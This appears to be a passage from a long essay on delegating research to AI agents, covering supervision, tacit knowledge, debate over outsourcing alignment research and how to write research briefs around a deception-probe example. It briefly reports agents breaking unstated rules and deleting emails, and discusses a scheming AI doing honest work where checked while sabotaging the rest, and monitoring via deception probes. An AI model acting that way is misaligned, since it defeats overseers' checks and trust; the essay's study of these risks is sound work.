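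## How supervisors pass on research standards

Whoever combines delegated results has to tell good work from bad, and written criteria are rarely enough to teach that. The agents in the shadow evaluations had the NeurIPS review form and still wrote papers that experts rejected. Human researchers mostly learn this judgment over several years as doctoral students, from people who already have it.

For *Critical Mass and Pedagogic Continuity*, Delamont and colleagues (1997) did fieldwork among doctoral students, their supervisors and postdoctoral researchers in biochemistry, artificial intelligence and physical geography. They describe research groups passing on knowledge, skills and assumptions from one generation to the next while students work on "standardised packages". A beginner benefits from a first problem whose answer the group roughly knows, because if her measurement comes out wrong,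 somebody can tell her that she has made a mistake and not a discovery. The Glasgow physicists had nobody to tell them this when they tried twenty suspensions on a crystal that turned out to be poor.

### Making a researcher's thinking visible

Much of the research on doctoral supervision relies on a theory called cognitive apprenticeship. The education researchers Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Ann Holum explain it in AFT's *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a 1991 article for the American Federation of Teachers. (This Collins is not the sociologist who studied the laser builders.)

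In a traditional apprenticeship, a master tailor lets the apprentice watch (modelling), gives her part of the work with enough help to manage it (scaffolding), comments as she goes (coaching), and withdraws the help as she improves (fading). The apprentice can see every stitch, but a doctoral student can't see her supervisor decide that an experiment isn't worth running. The supervisor therefore has to think aloud, and the student has to explain her own reasoning so that the supervisor can correct it.

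The article's evidence comes from schools. In one method, reciprocal teaching, a teacher and a few children read a paragraph. One of them then asks a question about it, summarises it, and perhaps predicts what comes next. The teacher goes first, and the children take over with less and less help. In a pilot study, poor readers who worked individually with a teacher went from 15 to 85 percent on comprehension tests after about twenty sessions. Six months later they scored 60 percent, and one more session brought them back to 85. Groups of four to seven in ordinary classrooms went from about 40 to 80 percent.

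The article suggests that this works so well partly because the children watch the teacher knowing they will soon have to do the same thing. It also suggests that judging each other's questions helps, because a child who has to say what is wrong with a question puts into words part of what she had only sensed.

Designing an experiment is far harder than summarising a paragraph, but a supervisor can teach it with the same methods. She can work through a messy dataset in front of a student, or have the student criticise a weak paper as well as read strong ones. When she marks up a draft, she shows the student how a standard applies to a sentence they wrote, while they still remember what they meant by it. A style guide can contain the same standard, but the student has to notice that their sentence breaks it.

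### Who does the teaching in a laboratory

Supervision in practice is often patchier than the theory suggests. In *Cognitive Apprenticeship and the Supervision of Science and Engineering Research Assistants*, Maher, Gilmore and colleagues (2013) interviewed eight first-year doctoral students at an American university and their supervisors. They also scored a research proposal from each student in the autumn and again, after revision, in the spring. They found abundant evidence for the "cognitive" part of cognitive apprenticeship but questionable evidence for the "apprenticeship" part.

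One student, called Li in the study, worked alone on colon cancer in mice but met his supervisor regularly. She liked to give him the whole picture first and then break it into tasks for the coming weeks, so he knew the purpose of each task. Even so, she sometimes had to say things twice and draw them "so that we are on the same page". Li started at novice level or below on most parts of the scoring scheme, and by spring he had reached at least the intermediate level on all of them. The scorers knew whose proposals they were reading and usually scored the same student both times, so they may have expected to see progress.

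Another student, Kate, was a peripheral member of her team. Her supervisor's money had run out, his other two students were about to leave, and her database skills were weak. She still met him two or three times a week to work on papers and grant proposals. When the interviewers asked what had made her a better researcher, she said, "Conferences—actually seeing people do stuff."

Students also learn from people other than their supervisors. In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom and the United States*, 26 of 32 students said they had learned their techniques mainly from postdocs or more senior students. A supervisor who wrote down everything she taught her students would leave out most of what they learned at the bench. Groups differ too, and *Rhythms of work*, a study of sixteen science doctoral students, found more variety in how the students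 worked than earlier accounts had assumed.

Some of what students pick up is hard to write down. *Replication After Collins*, a study of psychologists repeating earlier experiments, describes a research assistant who had to learn to be "strict and cold" to put participants under stress. She copied her supervisor's manner and practised before the experiment began. The supervisor thought it also helped trainees to have been participants themselves. The protocol could include the instruction "be strict and cold", but someone who had never seen it done might come across as merely rude, or as too polite to cause any stress.

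### Predicting the supervisor's verdict

A student who only hears her supervisor's verdicts can take a long time to see the pattern behind them. She can learn it faster by predicting each verdict before she hears it. Suppose she lists ten possible follow-ups to the deception probe experiment and scores each from 1 to 10 on how worthwhile it is. Her supervisor scores the same list without seeing the student's scores, and they start by discussing the item on which they differ most. The student might have given an 8 to a test on twenty more models, while the supervisor gave it a 2 because no result would change which probe the team uses. The supervisor probably would never have thought to state that rule because it was obvious to her.

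The exercise avoids Collins's problem of mismatched salience, because a disagreement shows what one person knows and the other doesn't. It has the same basis as reciprocal teaching, where children try the task and then compare their summaries with the teacher's. The exercise can also teach a student her supervisor's prejudices. A supervisor's score is only an opinion until somebody runs the experiment, so the student and supervisor should sometimes check their predictions against the results.

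A delegator can use the same exercise with an agent. If she asks it to rank its planned experiments before she comments on them, the ranking will reveal gaps in her brief that the agent's questions might not. It isn't clear, though, that an agent can remember the lesson and apply it next month, as a student does.

### Whether a language model has tacit knowledge

Two writers took different views in 2026 on whether AI systems have tacit knowledge. In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Yongjun Zhang uses "vibe researching" for work in which a scholar describes what to study and AI agents carry it out. Zhang argues that AI systems work with explicit, codified knowledge and "have no access to the tacit dimension". In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that models have a great deal of implicit knowledge, all of it from training,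 but no reliable way to build more from what they encounter when people use them.

In a private session, Lee gave ChatGPT five paragraphs of an essay he had written in 2012 and never published. It did not identify the author with certainty, but after four more paragraphs it named Lee with some confidence. When he asked how it had identified him, it replied that nothing in the text uniquely identified him. Lee's colleague and two other journalists had also seen models recognise authors from unpublished prose.

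This is close to Polanyi's example of recognising a face without being able to say how. The case is only an anecdote, and a model's explanation of its own answer isn't reliable, so ChatGPT may have used a simple clue that it didn't report. But if a skill counts as tacit when its user can't explain it, Zhang's claim is too strong. It seems to assume that a system trained on text learns only what the text states. Lee never wrote down the rules of his style, but the model learned to recognise it from articles about other things.

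Zhang's own examples are harder to dismiss. A model can produce a competent plan for a study of residential segregation, but it can't determine whether leading scholars find that angle tired, or whether a particular editor prefers structural explanations to behavioural ones. People learn these things in conversation and from rejections, and hardly anyone publishes them. Collins and Thorne made much the same point about physicists. Still, some of this knowledge is tacit only in Collins's weakest sense, because a delegator who knows that an editor dislikes behavioural arguments can write that in the instructions.

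So Lee is probably right about what training provides, and Zhang about what the training data lacks. The probe researcher can expect a good model to have some feel for a competent machine-learning paper, but none for the standards her own group has worked out since it was trained. On Lee's account, it won't develop that feel by working for her.

Lee's reason is that a person's brain keeps learning all day, whereas a model's weights stay fixed once training ends. A scientist who runs a hundred experiments forms hunches that she can't yet explain. An agent that runs the same hundred can keep the results in its context window or in files, but Lee argues that it doesn't absorb them in the same rich way. He calls a trained model's ability to learn new patterns "greatly reduced" rather than absent. Worked examples, for instance, improved the answers of Reppert and colleagues' model without changing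 its weights. That improvement lasts only while the examples are in the context window, and a few examples provide much less experience than a hundred experiments.

### Examples, corrections, notes and further training

Zhang has built a plugin for Claude Code that tries to pass on standards through examples. Its 26 specialised skills cover social science research from the first idea to the journal submission. The writing skill has a library of 127 published papers: 32 by Zhang, 8 by collaborators and 87 from leading journals. Notes on each paper record details such as how it opens, how it claims a gap in the literature and how densely it cites. A separate collection sorts passages by purpose, and the agent can open the full paper if the notes aren't enough.

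These examples probably help an agent write something that reads like a sociology article. But every paper in the library got published, so the agent never sees what Zhang or a journal turned down, or why. The notes also mainly concern style. They say little about whether a question deserved a paper in the first place, and a collection of published papers can't show that very well, since somebody thought that all of them did. A supervisor's folder of abandoned projects would be more informative if each came with a sentence on why it stopped. (Zhang offers the plugin as an illustration and doesn't measure whether the library helps.)

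Another part of the plugin tries to learn from experience by checking the other skills' output against quality checklists and revising their instructions. This could fix a recurring slip, such as a missing robustness check. But somebody has to write the checklist, or the agent has to invent a standard, so this process doesn't supply the judgement that the checklist lacks. The plugin can also learn the wrong lesson, as happened when Kirgis and colleagues asked a model to improve their scaffold.

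A delegator's own corrections are better material if she keeps them attached to the work they correct. Suppose she writes "too strong for one dataset" beside a claim. If the agent saves this as a rule to hedge its claims, it may weaken the next claim too, even if that claim rests on twelve datasets. If it saves the original sentence, her comment and the corrected sentence, it can at least compare the new case with the old one. A student with a marked-up draft has all three and can also ask what the comment meant.

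Notes and memory files carry such lessons into the next session, but Lee compares an agent that relies on them to an office with a different temporary worker every week. Each worker arrives with good general training and spends several hours on the last day writing notes for the next one. The notes contain only what the departing worker noticed and could put into words. A new worker may learn from them that a client was unhappy, but not how that client sounds just before complaining.

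Further training is the most direct answer to Lee because it is the only one of these substitutes that changes the model itself. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers training an AI to imitate a top researcher. If the AI did this so reliably that people trusted its work even where they couldn't check it, they would have a copy of the researcher's judgement without the researcher having to explain it. Carlsmith thinks it is very much an open question whether this would work, even in principle.

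One obstacle is that alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work and few experts to give feedback. Another, which follows from the theory of apprenticeship, is that Bob's papers record his conclusions, while his students learned from hearing him reject ideas on the way to them. A model trained only on the papers is like a student who has read everything her supervisor wrote but never met him. Drafts, comments and recorded meetings would presumably help, so a group that hopes to train a model on its judgement one day has a reason to start keeping them now.

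A delegator can check cheaply whether any of these substitutes worked. She takes thirty past proposals that she accepted or rejected, gives the agent twenty with her reasons, and asks it to predict her verdict on the other ten. If her verdicts are evenly split, an agent that guesses will get eight or more right about one time in 18:

(45 + 10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.055

A score of nine or ten would be encouraging, and she could use the misses to decide what to explain next. The test can't show that the agent will do well on a kind of proposal she has never seen, but she might not know her own standard for that kind either.

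Loosening control by stages is harder to copy with AI. A supervisor lets a student choose her own experiments partly because her results have been good, and partly because the supervisor has watched her work and believes she is trying to get things right. Carlsmith describes the first as evaluating the output and the second as evaluating the process behind it. For example, someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and how. He thinks evidence about the process is harder to get with AI systems than with colleagues. This evidence also goes out of date, because a delegator who switches to a new model can't assume it has the old one's habits.

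### Seven perpendicular red lines

Everything so far assumes that the delegator has good standards to pass on. In alignment research, the delegator may lack them, because nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as intended when it is much smarter than people. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that the delegator's ignorance is likely to be the main obstacle to handing alignment research to AI.

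In a comedy sketch, a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. A ten-page brief wouldn't help, because the client doesn't know which requests make sense.

A supervisor's ignorance also affects whom she hires. Wentworth cites the programmer and investor Paul Graham's observation that a person without taste can't pick a good designer because she can't judge the portfolio. Choosing which behaviour to prompt for or reward in an AI system is the equivalent of hiring. A person who can't tell expert writing on alignment from a confident imitation will reward both. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* calls this worry "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that the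 AI would learn to repeat its trainers' bad ideas.

The part of the argument that matters most is that the client doesn't find out. People usually improve a process by seeing what went wrong and fixing it, but she has seen nothing go wrong. In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of its plan. An engineer looks inside the model and finds that it is only working out what text would usually follow the question. The engineer's boss is relieved that the model isn't lying and trusts the answer, though the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is any good. (The example fits the models of the time better than today's, which have had a lot of training in answering questions. Wentworth says that he expects real failures to be subtler.)

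Better software could prevent some mistakes, but its designers would have to know which mistakes to prevent. Wentworth therefore advises anyone who hopes to delegate alignment research to study its hard parts first. He thinks even partial knowledge helps, because a client who understands somewhat more will usually catch more mistakes.

### Judging a plane without being able to build one

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Jonathan Paulson objected that the argument proves too much. Nobody at Apple could design an iPhone alone, and the head of Boeing couldn't design a modern plane, yet both companies sell products that work. Paulson wrote that people can delegate because it is often easier to become confident that work is right than to do it.

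Wentworth replied that successful delegation usually has some other explanation. Often the delegator could have done any single piece herself, as he thinks Steve Jobs could at Apple. Or she is buying something standardised, like a simple will, where other experts would notice a bad job even if she wouldn't. He expects Boeing's planes are "wildly suboptimal" in many ways. He offers no evidence for that, and a safe plane that could be better is a much milder failure than the one his post describes. He does say he means that problems are the default, not a certainty.

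A commenter called DirectedEvolution argued that, to succeed, a client without expertise needs a result that non-experts can check, a reward that experts believe in, and an achievable goal. President Kennedy didn't need to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon, and a standard trial can show that a vaccine works to people who couldn't have invented it. Louis XV had the money to reward a smallpox vaccine, but his era had no standard way to test one. DirectedEvolution and Wentworth largely agreed that alignment as a whole has the same problem, although DirectedEvolution thought that people can already check some pieces of it.

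Simon Fischer gave the everyday example of a client who orders an app and clicks through it to see whether it works. Wentworth replied that his uncle, who runs a septic business, had paid for a customer-tracking app that turned out slow and buggy. Fischer pointed out that the uncle had noticed. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle couldn't tell in advance which developers were competent and couldn't afford to pay one after another for a whole app.

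Fischer thought this was a practical difficulty that didn't support the general claim, and AI makes his reply stronger. A delegator can have five agents each build the app and keep the best version, for a small fraction of what the uncle paid. But this helps only if she can tell which version is best. A client who knows little about safety and receives five convincing safety assessments still can't tell which is best.

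Steven Byrnes objected that if people can't recognise a good solution to alignment when an AI offers one, they can't recognise their own either, so the argument gives no reason to prefer human research. Wentworth replied that people who want to hand over the problem are usually trying to avoid its hard parts, and so understand it less well than those who work on it. Holden Karnofsky said this didn't describe him. He thinks people should do alignment research now, partly to be in a better position to automate it later. He also thinks that if today's researchers would succeed with much more time, they would be reasonably likely to succeed with many roughly human-level AIs. Wentworth called him a good role model, and the two now disagree mainly about how many of the people planning to automate alignment research are like Karnofsky.

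Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the post later, thought it neglected the main hope of those who want to delegate, which is that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. If that were mostly false, she noted, somebody who solved alignment could never convince anyone else. But she agreed that a reckless company might consult its own AI and carry out the reckless plan it suggested. Another commenter, aysja, doubted that recognising good work would stay easy as the AI became more capable. A flaw can go unnoticed in any part of a proposal that people fail to measure or understand, and a capable system with other aims could put one there on purpose.

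The earlier cases support Kosoy's principle for experts. Nguyen and Africa hadn't written down what would make a paper unacceptable, but each recognized it when he saw it, and Nguyen could name the earlier work that an agent had unknowingly repeated. Ought's film judges knew less. They had only a few quotes, and they accepted false claims because they didn't notice what was missing. Wentworth's argument therefore applies to a delegator to the extent that she resembles the judges more than the two reviewers, and everybody may resemble the judges on the question of how to align a superhuman AI.

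### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith accepts that people may be unable to evaluate some alignment research, and proposes starting with the research they can evaluate. He sorts research by how people judge it. They judge some work by whether a number goes up or down, as with PGR for the agents on the weak-to-strong problem. In what he calls normal science, no single number decides the result, but experiments can test an interpretation and mathematicians can check a proof. Conceptual research has neither kind of check, so people can only think about it and argue.

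He considers humanity's record in normal science fairly good, with a lot of clear progress and expert agreement. Its record in philosophy, futurism and political debate is much weaker, and disagreements there can last indefinitely. He thinks much of alignment research resembles normal science, such as experiments on how models generalise or studies of their internal workings. Other parts are conceptual, including overall safety strategies and arguments about methods that nobody can test yet.

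Carlsmith's plan is to automate experimental alignment research first and then use it to help with the conceptual part. Once agents can do experimental work as well as the best people, they can run huge numbers of studies on evaluation itself. They might test whether a debate between two AIs leads human judges to the right answer, or whether a model that is honest on questions people can check stays honest on ones they can't. People would then know better how far to trust an agent's conceptual work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI that can safely do alignment research at the level of top experts won't take a major conceptual advance, though he thinks the full path to safe superintelligence will require conceptual work.

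This answers part of Wentworth's argument. A client who can't judge a theory of alignment may still be able to judge whether an experiment used a fair comparison, and each result she checks can teach her something about the theory. But she needs some understanding to choose the experiments, and Wentworth would say that the hard problems are the ones where she doesn't know what to test. Carlsmith's plan also depends on results carrying over from questions with known answers to questions without them. Kosoy questioned this in her review, asking how non-experts could know that an AI's training had prepared it for the real task.

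Deliberate deception would make this worse. An AI with hidden aims could do honest work wherever people can check it and sabotage the rest, so a long record of good experiments would be weak evidence about its conceptual work. Carlsmith therefore treats detecting and preventing such scheming as an especially important part of judging the process. He is somewhat reassured that companies also need good evaluation in biology, product design and their own AI development, and will pay to improve it, but he worries that those improvements may come too late for alignment.

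Carlsmith notes that human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is also unclear whose standards to pass on. A doctoral student whose supervisor and examiner want different things usually learns something from both, but a model trained on the average of their verdicts might learn only to write papers that neither would object to.

Even for ordinary experiments, someone must still be able to check the work. Zhang argues that a researcher who has never coded interview transcripts by hand can't tell whether an AI's analysis picked out the right themes. He concludes that "verification requires the same expertise as production." That is too strong as a general rule, as the Moon landing shows, but it seems about right for work whose flaws don't show in the finished product. Zhang advises researchers to keep doing some of the tasks they delegate, such as by writing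 a first draft before reading the agent's. Supervisors should also identify the tasks that mainly serve to train their students, and not give those to agents. Many of these will be the small problems with known answers that supervisors give to beginners, which are also the easiest to hand to an agent.

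## What a research brief should contain

A fuller brief helps when the recipient would otherwise lack information it needs, but it helps much less when the recipient loses information it was given or can't make the necessary judgement. Still, much of what went wrong in the earlier cases came from missing information that the delegator could have supplied in a sentence or two.

### Eight items and the cases behind them

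A brief for a research task should cover:

1. The purpose, including the decision that depends on the result. The Personas authors didn't mention what anyone would use a space of traits for, and their agent missed that part of the project.
2. The exact question. When a lead agent asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", its subagents studied two different shortages.
3. What the delegator already knows and has tried. Nguyen knew that certain signals inside the model don't work, and his agent spent hours finding that out.
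4. Constraints. An agent that had lost the rule to wait for approval deleted ten emails.
5. Definitions, names and formats that the recipient must copy word for word. One lead agent paraphrased the field name `file_data`, and the finished program never read the contract it was meant to review.
6. The standard of evidence, with one result that would meet it and one that wouldn't. A few worked examples raised the accuracy of Ought's model from 61 to 70 percent on one task.
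7. When to stop and when to ask. Two of the NeurIPS agents finished with more than half their money unspent, and another burned through all of it in just over two days.
8. The form of the result. Film judges who got only a claim and a few quotes accepted false claims that they could have caught by reading the whole review.

The evidence for these items is uneven. Researchers have counted the lost field names and the dropped constraints, and Reppert and colleagues measured the effect of their examples. The support for stating the purpose comes mostly from Africa's comments on one paper, and Chen and colleagues' agents did well without knowing what the repaired models were for, because the researchers had already turned the purpose into a score. The evidence on listing past attempts is mixed, since a record of failures sped agents up but could also hold a capable one back. Only judgement supports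 the advice to set a bad example beside the good one, say when to stop, and fix the form of the result. The cases show problems that these steps might have prevented, but nobody tested whether they would.

### Missing goals, context and constraints

Few of those cases compare the same task with and without one part of the brief. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison systematically, though for practical computer jobs such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, not for research. The researchers wrote a full version of each of 48 tasks, then six weaker versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version in four different scaffolds, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and broke none of its rules, including any it hadn't seen.

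| Version of the task | Finished | Kept the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal is easy to notice, because the agent usually doesn't finish. Missing context is also noticeable, because those runs used about 55 percent more tokens than runs with the full brief. When the constraints were missing, agents finished just as often, but every finished run had broken a rule, and a delegator couldn't have seen this from the output alone.

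The zero success rate without the rule is partly a result of the study's design. Huang and colleagues gave the agents some tools that broke the rules, so the agents had more chances to go wrong than in most ordinary work. Their "goal" is also the thing to produce, not the reason for producing it, so the study provides little evidence about the value of stating a purpose. But it does support writing constraints down even when the delegator can't word them well. With an ambiguous rule, 33.7 percent of runs succeeded, compared with none when the rule was absent.

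### The probe request, before and after

The alignment researcher's original request was to "check whether the deception probe still works after fine-tuning." An agent could reply:

> The probe still works after fine-tuning. When retrained on the fine-tuned models, it reaches an average AUC of 0.98 on held-out examples, compared with 0.96 before.

All of this could be true and still be no use to her on Friday. The agent tested a new probe instead of the frozen one that is in use. The average includes the debugging model. The held-out examples may be plain factual lies or, worse, the 400 audit transcripts.

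The agent would even have a precedent for retraining, since *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes training new probes on activations from fine-tuned models. This is a sensible way to test whether the activations still contain the information.

Here is a fuller brief, with fictional names and figures, next to the error that each part should prevent.

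| Text of the brief | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| On Friday we decide whether the probe now in use can go on guarding `support-a` and `support-b`, which we have just fine-tuned. If it can't, we switch to a retrained one. | The agent tests the wrong probe, or delivers on Monday. |
| Does the frozen probe, `probe_v3`, still separate honest from deceptive replies in those two models? Ignore the small model in `test/`. | The agent averages in a model that no customer uses. |
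| Lena retrained the probe last month and it worked (`notes/retrain.md`), so don't repeat that. Nobody has checked how the new customer-service style affects `probe_v3`. | The agent repeats a known result, or tests only familiar text. |
| Never open, copy or score anything in `audit_400/`. Don't change the probe or its alarm threshold. Repeat these rules word for word to any subagent. | The agent recalibrates the probe on the audit set and spoils it. |
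| A reply is deceptive if it states something the model has reason to think false, or leaves out a known fault in a product. Count replies, not conversations. Read activations at layer 20, at the last token of the reply. | The agent tests only for factual lies, or produces a number that nobody can compare with the old one. |
| We can live with a fall in AUC of 0.01. At 0.10 we replace the probe. In between, show us which replies it misses. Use at least 2,000 honest and 2,000 deceptive replies, and give 95 percent intervals. Good: "AUC on `support-a` fell from 0.96 to 0.91 (0.90 to 0.92), mostly on omitted faults." Bad: "The probe remains highly effective." | The agent calls a serious loss mild, or mistakes noise for a loss. |
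| First run `probe_v3` on the original models. If you don't get 0.96, give or take 0.01, stop and tell me. Ask before using labelled data from outside `eval/`. Send what you have by noon on Thursday. | The agent builds on a broken set-up, or is still polishing on Friday. |
| Send one page with a verdict for each model first, then AUC, false alarms and the share of deceptive replies caught at the current threshold. List the choices you made that I hadn't settled, and attach the score for every reply. | The researcher can't check the result or reuse it. |

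The left-hand column has about 300 words. While writing it, she also realizes that she had no plan for a drop between 0.01 and 0.10.

The brief needs the instruction about layers and tokens because existing methods differ. Kumar reads activations at the last token of the reply, *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses six layers and the tokens of the whole final exchange, and *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* averages over all the tokens. An agent that knows the literature could reasonably pick any of these. If it picked the wrong one, the old probe would get inputs unlike those it was trained on and would seem to have failed.

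She asks for results at the current threshold because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks replies. If fine-tuning raised every score by the same amount, the AUC wouldn't change, but many more honest replies would set off the alarm.

The sample size needed depends on her standard. Kumar tested each writing style on 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies. At that size, and with an AUC near 0.95, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of about ±0.02. That is narrow enough to detect a drop of 0.10 but too wide to confirm that a drop is under 0.01. With 2,000 of each, the interval shrinks to about ±0.007. The larger sample also helps measure false alarms, since 1 percent of 200 honest replies is two replies.

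### What to leave out

The brief doesn't explain what AUC is or how to load a model, because a capable agent already knows. It also leaves out some good experiments. Kumar compared probes with a classifier that saw only the text, and *Telling FIBS* compares them with the model's own answers to questions such as "Did you respond truthfully?" Both comparisons would help show whether the team needs a probe at all, but they wouldn't show whether `probe_v3` still works, and they would take time and attention away from that question.

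Precision can mislead too. The laser builders who got exact equations for their electrodes lost months on unnecessary machining. If a number is only a rough guide, the delegator should make that clear, for example by writing "at least 2,000". If she has an untested hunch about why the probe might fail, she should label it as a hunch or leave it out.

The brief also doesn't tell the agent how to get the models to produce deceptive replies or in what order to run the tests. Wen and colleagues' agents did worse with a prescribed workflow, and a list of steps also depends on everything going as expected. Suppose `support-b` refuses to answer most of the test prompts, which none of the steps cover. An agent that knows about Friday's decision can work out that it needs prompts closer to what customers ask, while one that has only the steps may report an AUC from the few replies it got.

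Some parts of the method belong in the brief because another result depends on them. For example, an existing probe only works if the agent reads the activations from the same place as before. Even when the brief leaves the method open, it should give the recipient the materials for the task. In Huang and colleagues' study, the context included the inputs and the instructions for submitting a result, and success fell by about three-quarters without that context.

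### Whether officers act as their commander intended

The US Army has commanders write down their purpose so that subordinates can adapt when a plan stops working. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, tested how well this works. Four battalion commanders and their staffs wrote orders for a simulated battle, and each order included a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders and briefed them to their battalion commander.

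The researchers prepared two surprises for each battalion. In one, a company could no longer complete its mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander said what he would expect his company commanders to do, and the company commanders thought aloud on video about what they would do.

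The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent. Shattuck and Woods argue that the true figure could be as low as 11. Three of the matches were accidental, because the officer had misread the situation. In three more, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines".

According to the researchers, the statements of intent contained enough information to deal with both surprises, but the officers who responded wrongly generally didn't refer to the statements. Some stuck to their original mission after it had stopped making sense, and a few waited for more information. In a separate article, *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck adds that the officers had worked for their commanders for between one week and 21 months, and that this made no clear difference.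 He also found that some of them disagreed with their commanders about doctrinal terms. A subordinate who defines "delay" differently, for example, may make the wrong decision, which is one more reason to copy definitions exactly.

The statements often prescribed a method as well, sometimes in great detail. Shattuck and Woods compare this to marking a single path across a map, which is no help once something unexpected blocks it. They cite a field study of technicians working with an automated adviser, in which the correct way to solve a problem differed from the planned one in 78 percent of cases. But they point out that looser orders make it harder for several subordinates to coordinate. Looser briefs likewise make it harder to coordinate agents whose results somebody has to combine.

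The study covered only four battalions, and all of them had a statement of intent, so it can't show how much the statements helped. A research agent can also stop and reread its brief more easily than an officer in battle can. The delegator could tell it to reread the purpose before changing its plan, though nobody seems to have tested whether that works.

### Read-back and hospital handovers

The company commanders had briefed their plans back, and their superiors had a chance to correct them. Yet many still acted against the commander's intent, probably because a plan can fit the orders while the two officers disagree about what to do if it fails. Shattuck and Woods suggest using hypothetical situations to check a subordinate's understanding. In the probe example, the researcher could ask what the agent would do if `probe_v3` passed on one model and failed on the other. If it says it would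 report the average, she knows it hasn't understood what Friday's decision is about.

Hospitals offer better figures on handover because doctors hand over the same kind of work at every change of shift. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) introduced the I-PASS system in nine training programmes for children's doctors in the United States and Canada. The name stands for the five things a handover should include: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver (a read-back by the doctor taking over).

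The researchers reviewed 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and errors that harmed a patient fell by 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3. Harm that nobody could have prevented stayed about the same, which suggests that the drop in errors wasn't just due to healthier patients or less careful record-keeping. The spoken handover took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

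I-PASS may not account for all of the improvement, because Starmer and colleagues compared each hospital only with its own earlier results and had no control group. Handovers improved at all nine sites, but errors fell significantly at only six. The doctors also got workshops, role-play and feedback from senior staff, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the read-back. A later study, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), found better handover documents 18 months on but no significant change in readmissions or in several complications. Better documents may not have improved patients' results, or the study may have been too small to detect the improvement.

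The 23 percent drop in errors may well not carry over to research. A ward handover has the same five parts every night, and the doctor taking over already knows how to treat patients. A research task is usually new to both sides, and the hardest part may be a judgement that the recipient can't make. An agent can also acknowledge a rule and then break it, as the NeurIPS agents did. But the check is still quick in research, since it takes the agent a few sentences and the researcher a minute.

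### When a brief costs more than it saves

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. One employee said the biggest obstacle was probably the "cold start problem": they knew a lot about the team's code that Claude didn't, and found it easier to do the work themselves than to perfect a prompt. Another said they probably wouldn't use Claude for a task that would take less than ten minutes. Staff preferred to delegate work that was easy to check. Some spent more time on certain tasks with Claude than without it because they had to clean up its code.

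These remarks suggest a simple rule. Delegating saves time if

time to brief + time to check + (chance of having to redo it × time to do it yourself) < time to do it yourself

Suppose the probe test would take the researcher six hours, or 360 minutes. The full brief takes her 40 minutes, checking the result takes 45, and there is a 30 percent chance she has to redo the work herself. Her expected time is 40 + 45 + 108 = 193 minutes, so she saves nearly three hours. A one-line request takes a minute to write, but if it leaves an 80 percent chance of redoing the work, her expected time is 1 + 45 + 288 = 334 minutes, and she saves less than half an hour. For a ten-minute task, four minutes of briefing, three of checking and a 30 percent chance of redoing it add up to an expected ten minutes, so on average she saves no time by handing it over.

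She has to guess how likely she is to have to redo the work, and people may guess badly. The rule also assumes that she will find the fault when she checks. The useless reply about the retrained probe would take a few seconds to read, and a tired person might accept it. That would lead to a bad decision on Friday rather than a lost afternoon.

Delegating has other advantages. The constraints and definitions will also apply to the next probe experiment, so if she saves them in the project's instruction file, she won't have to write them again. She can do something else while the agent works. Delegating also makes it possible to do work that would otherwise never get done. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude was of this kind. Such tasks are worth delegating if the result justifies the time spent on briefing and checking.

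A researcher who delegates a task doesn't get practice at it. In Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a November 2026 account of interviews with 17 scientists, an early-career biologist describes limiting the use of AI while learning skills to pass on to future students.

The figures in the rule also change quickly as models improve. In the first half of 2025, the research non-profit METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers and found that AI tools made them about 20 percent slower, a result that is now out of date. Anthropic notes that the likely reasons for the slowdown, such as large codebases and a lot of tacit knowledge, are also features of the tasks its own staff keep for themselves.

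METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but reports that the new data are unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI (METR, 2026). Those developers probably had the most to gain from AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models seem to speed developers up, and by more than the raw data show. It adds that many developers now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

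### Questions and check-ins after the start

A delegator can't rely on the agent to ask for what a short brief leaves out, because agents don't ask very often. Huang and colleagues tested agents on underspecified tasks in four scaffolds, the software around a model. In three of them, agents asked a question in about one run in ten. In the fourth they asked in about one in four, so the scaffold makes a big difference to how often agents ask.

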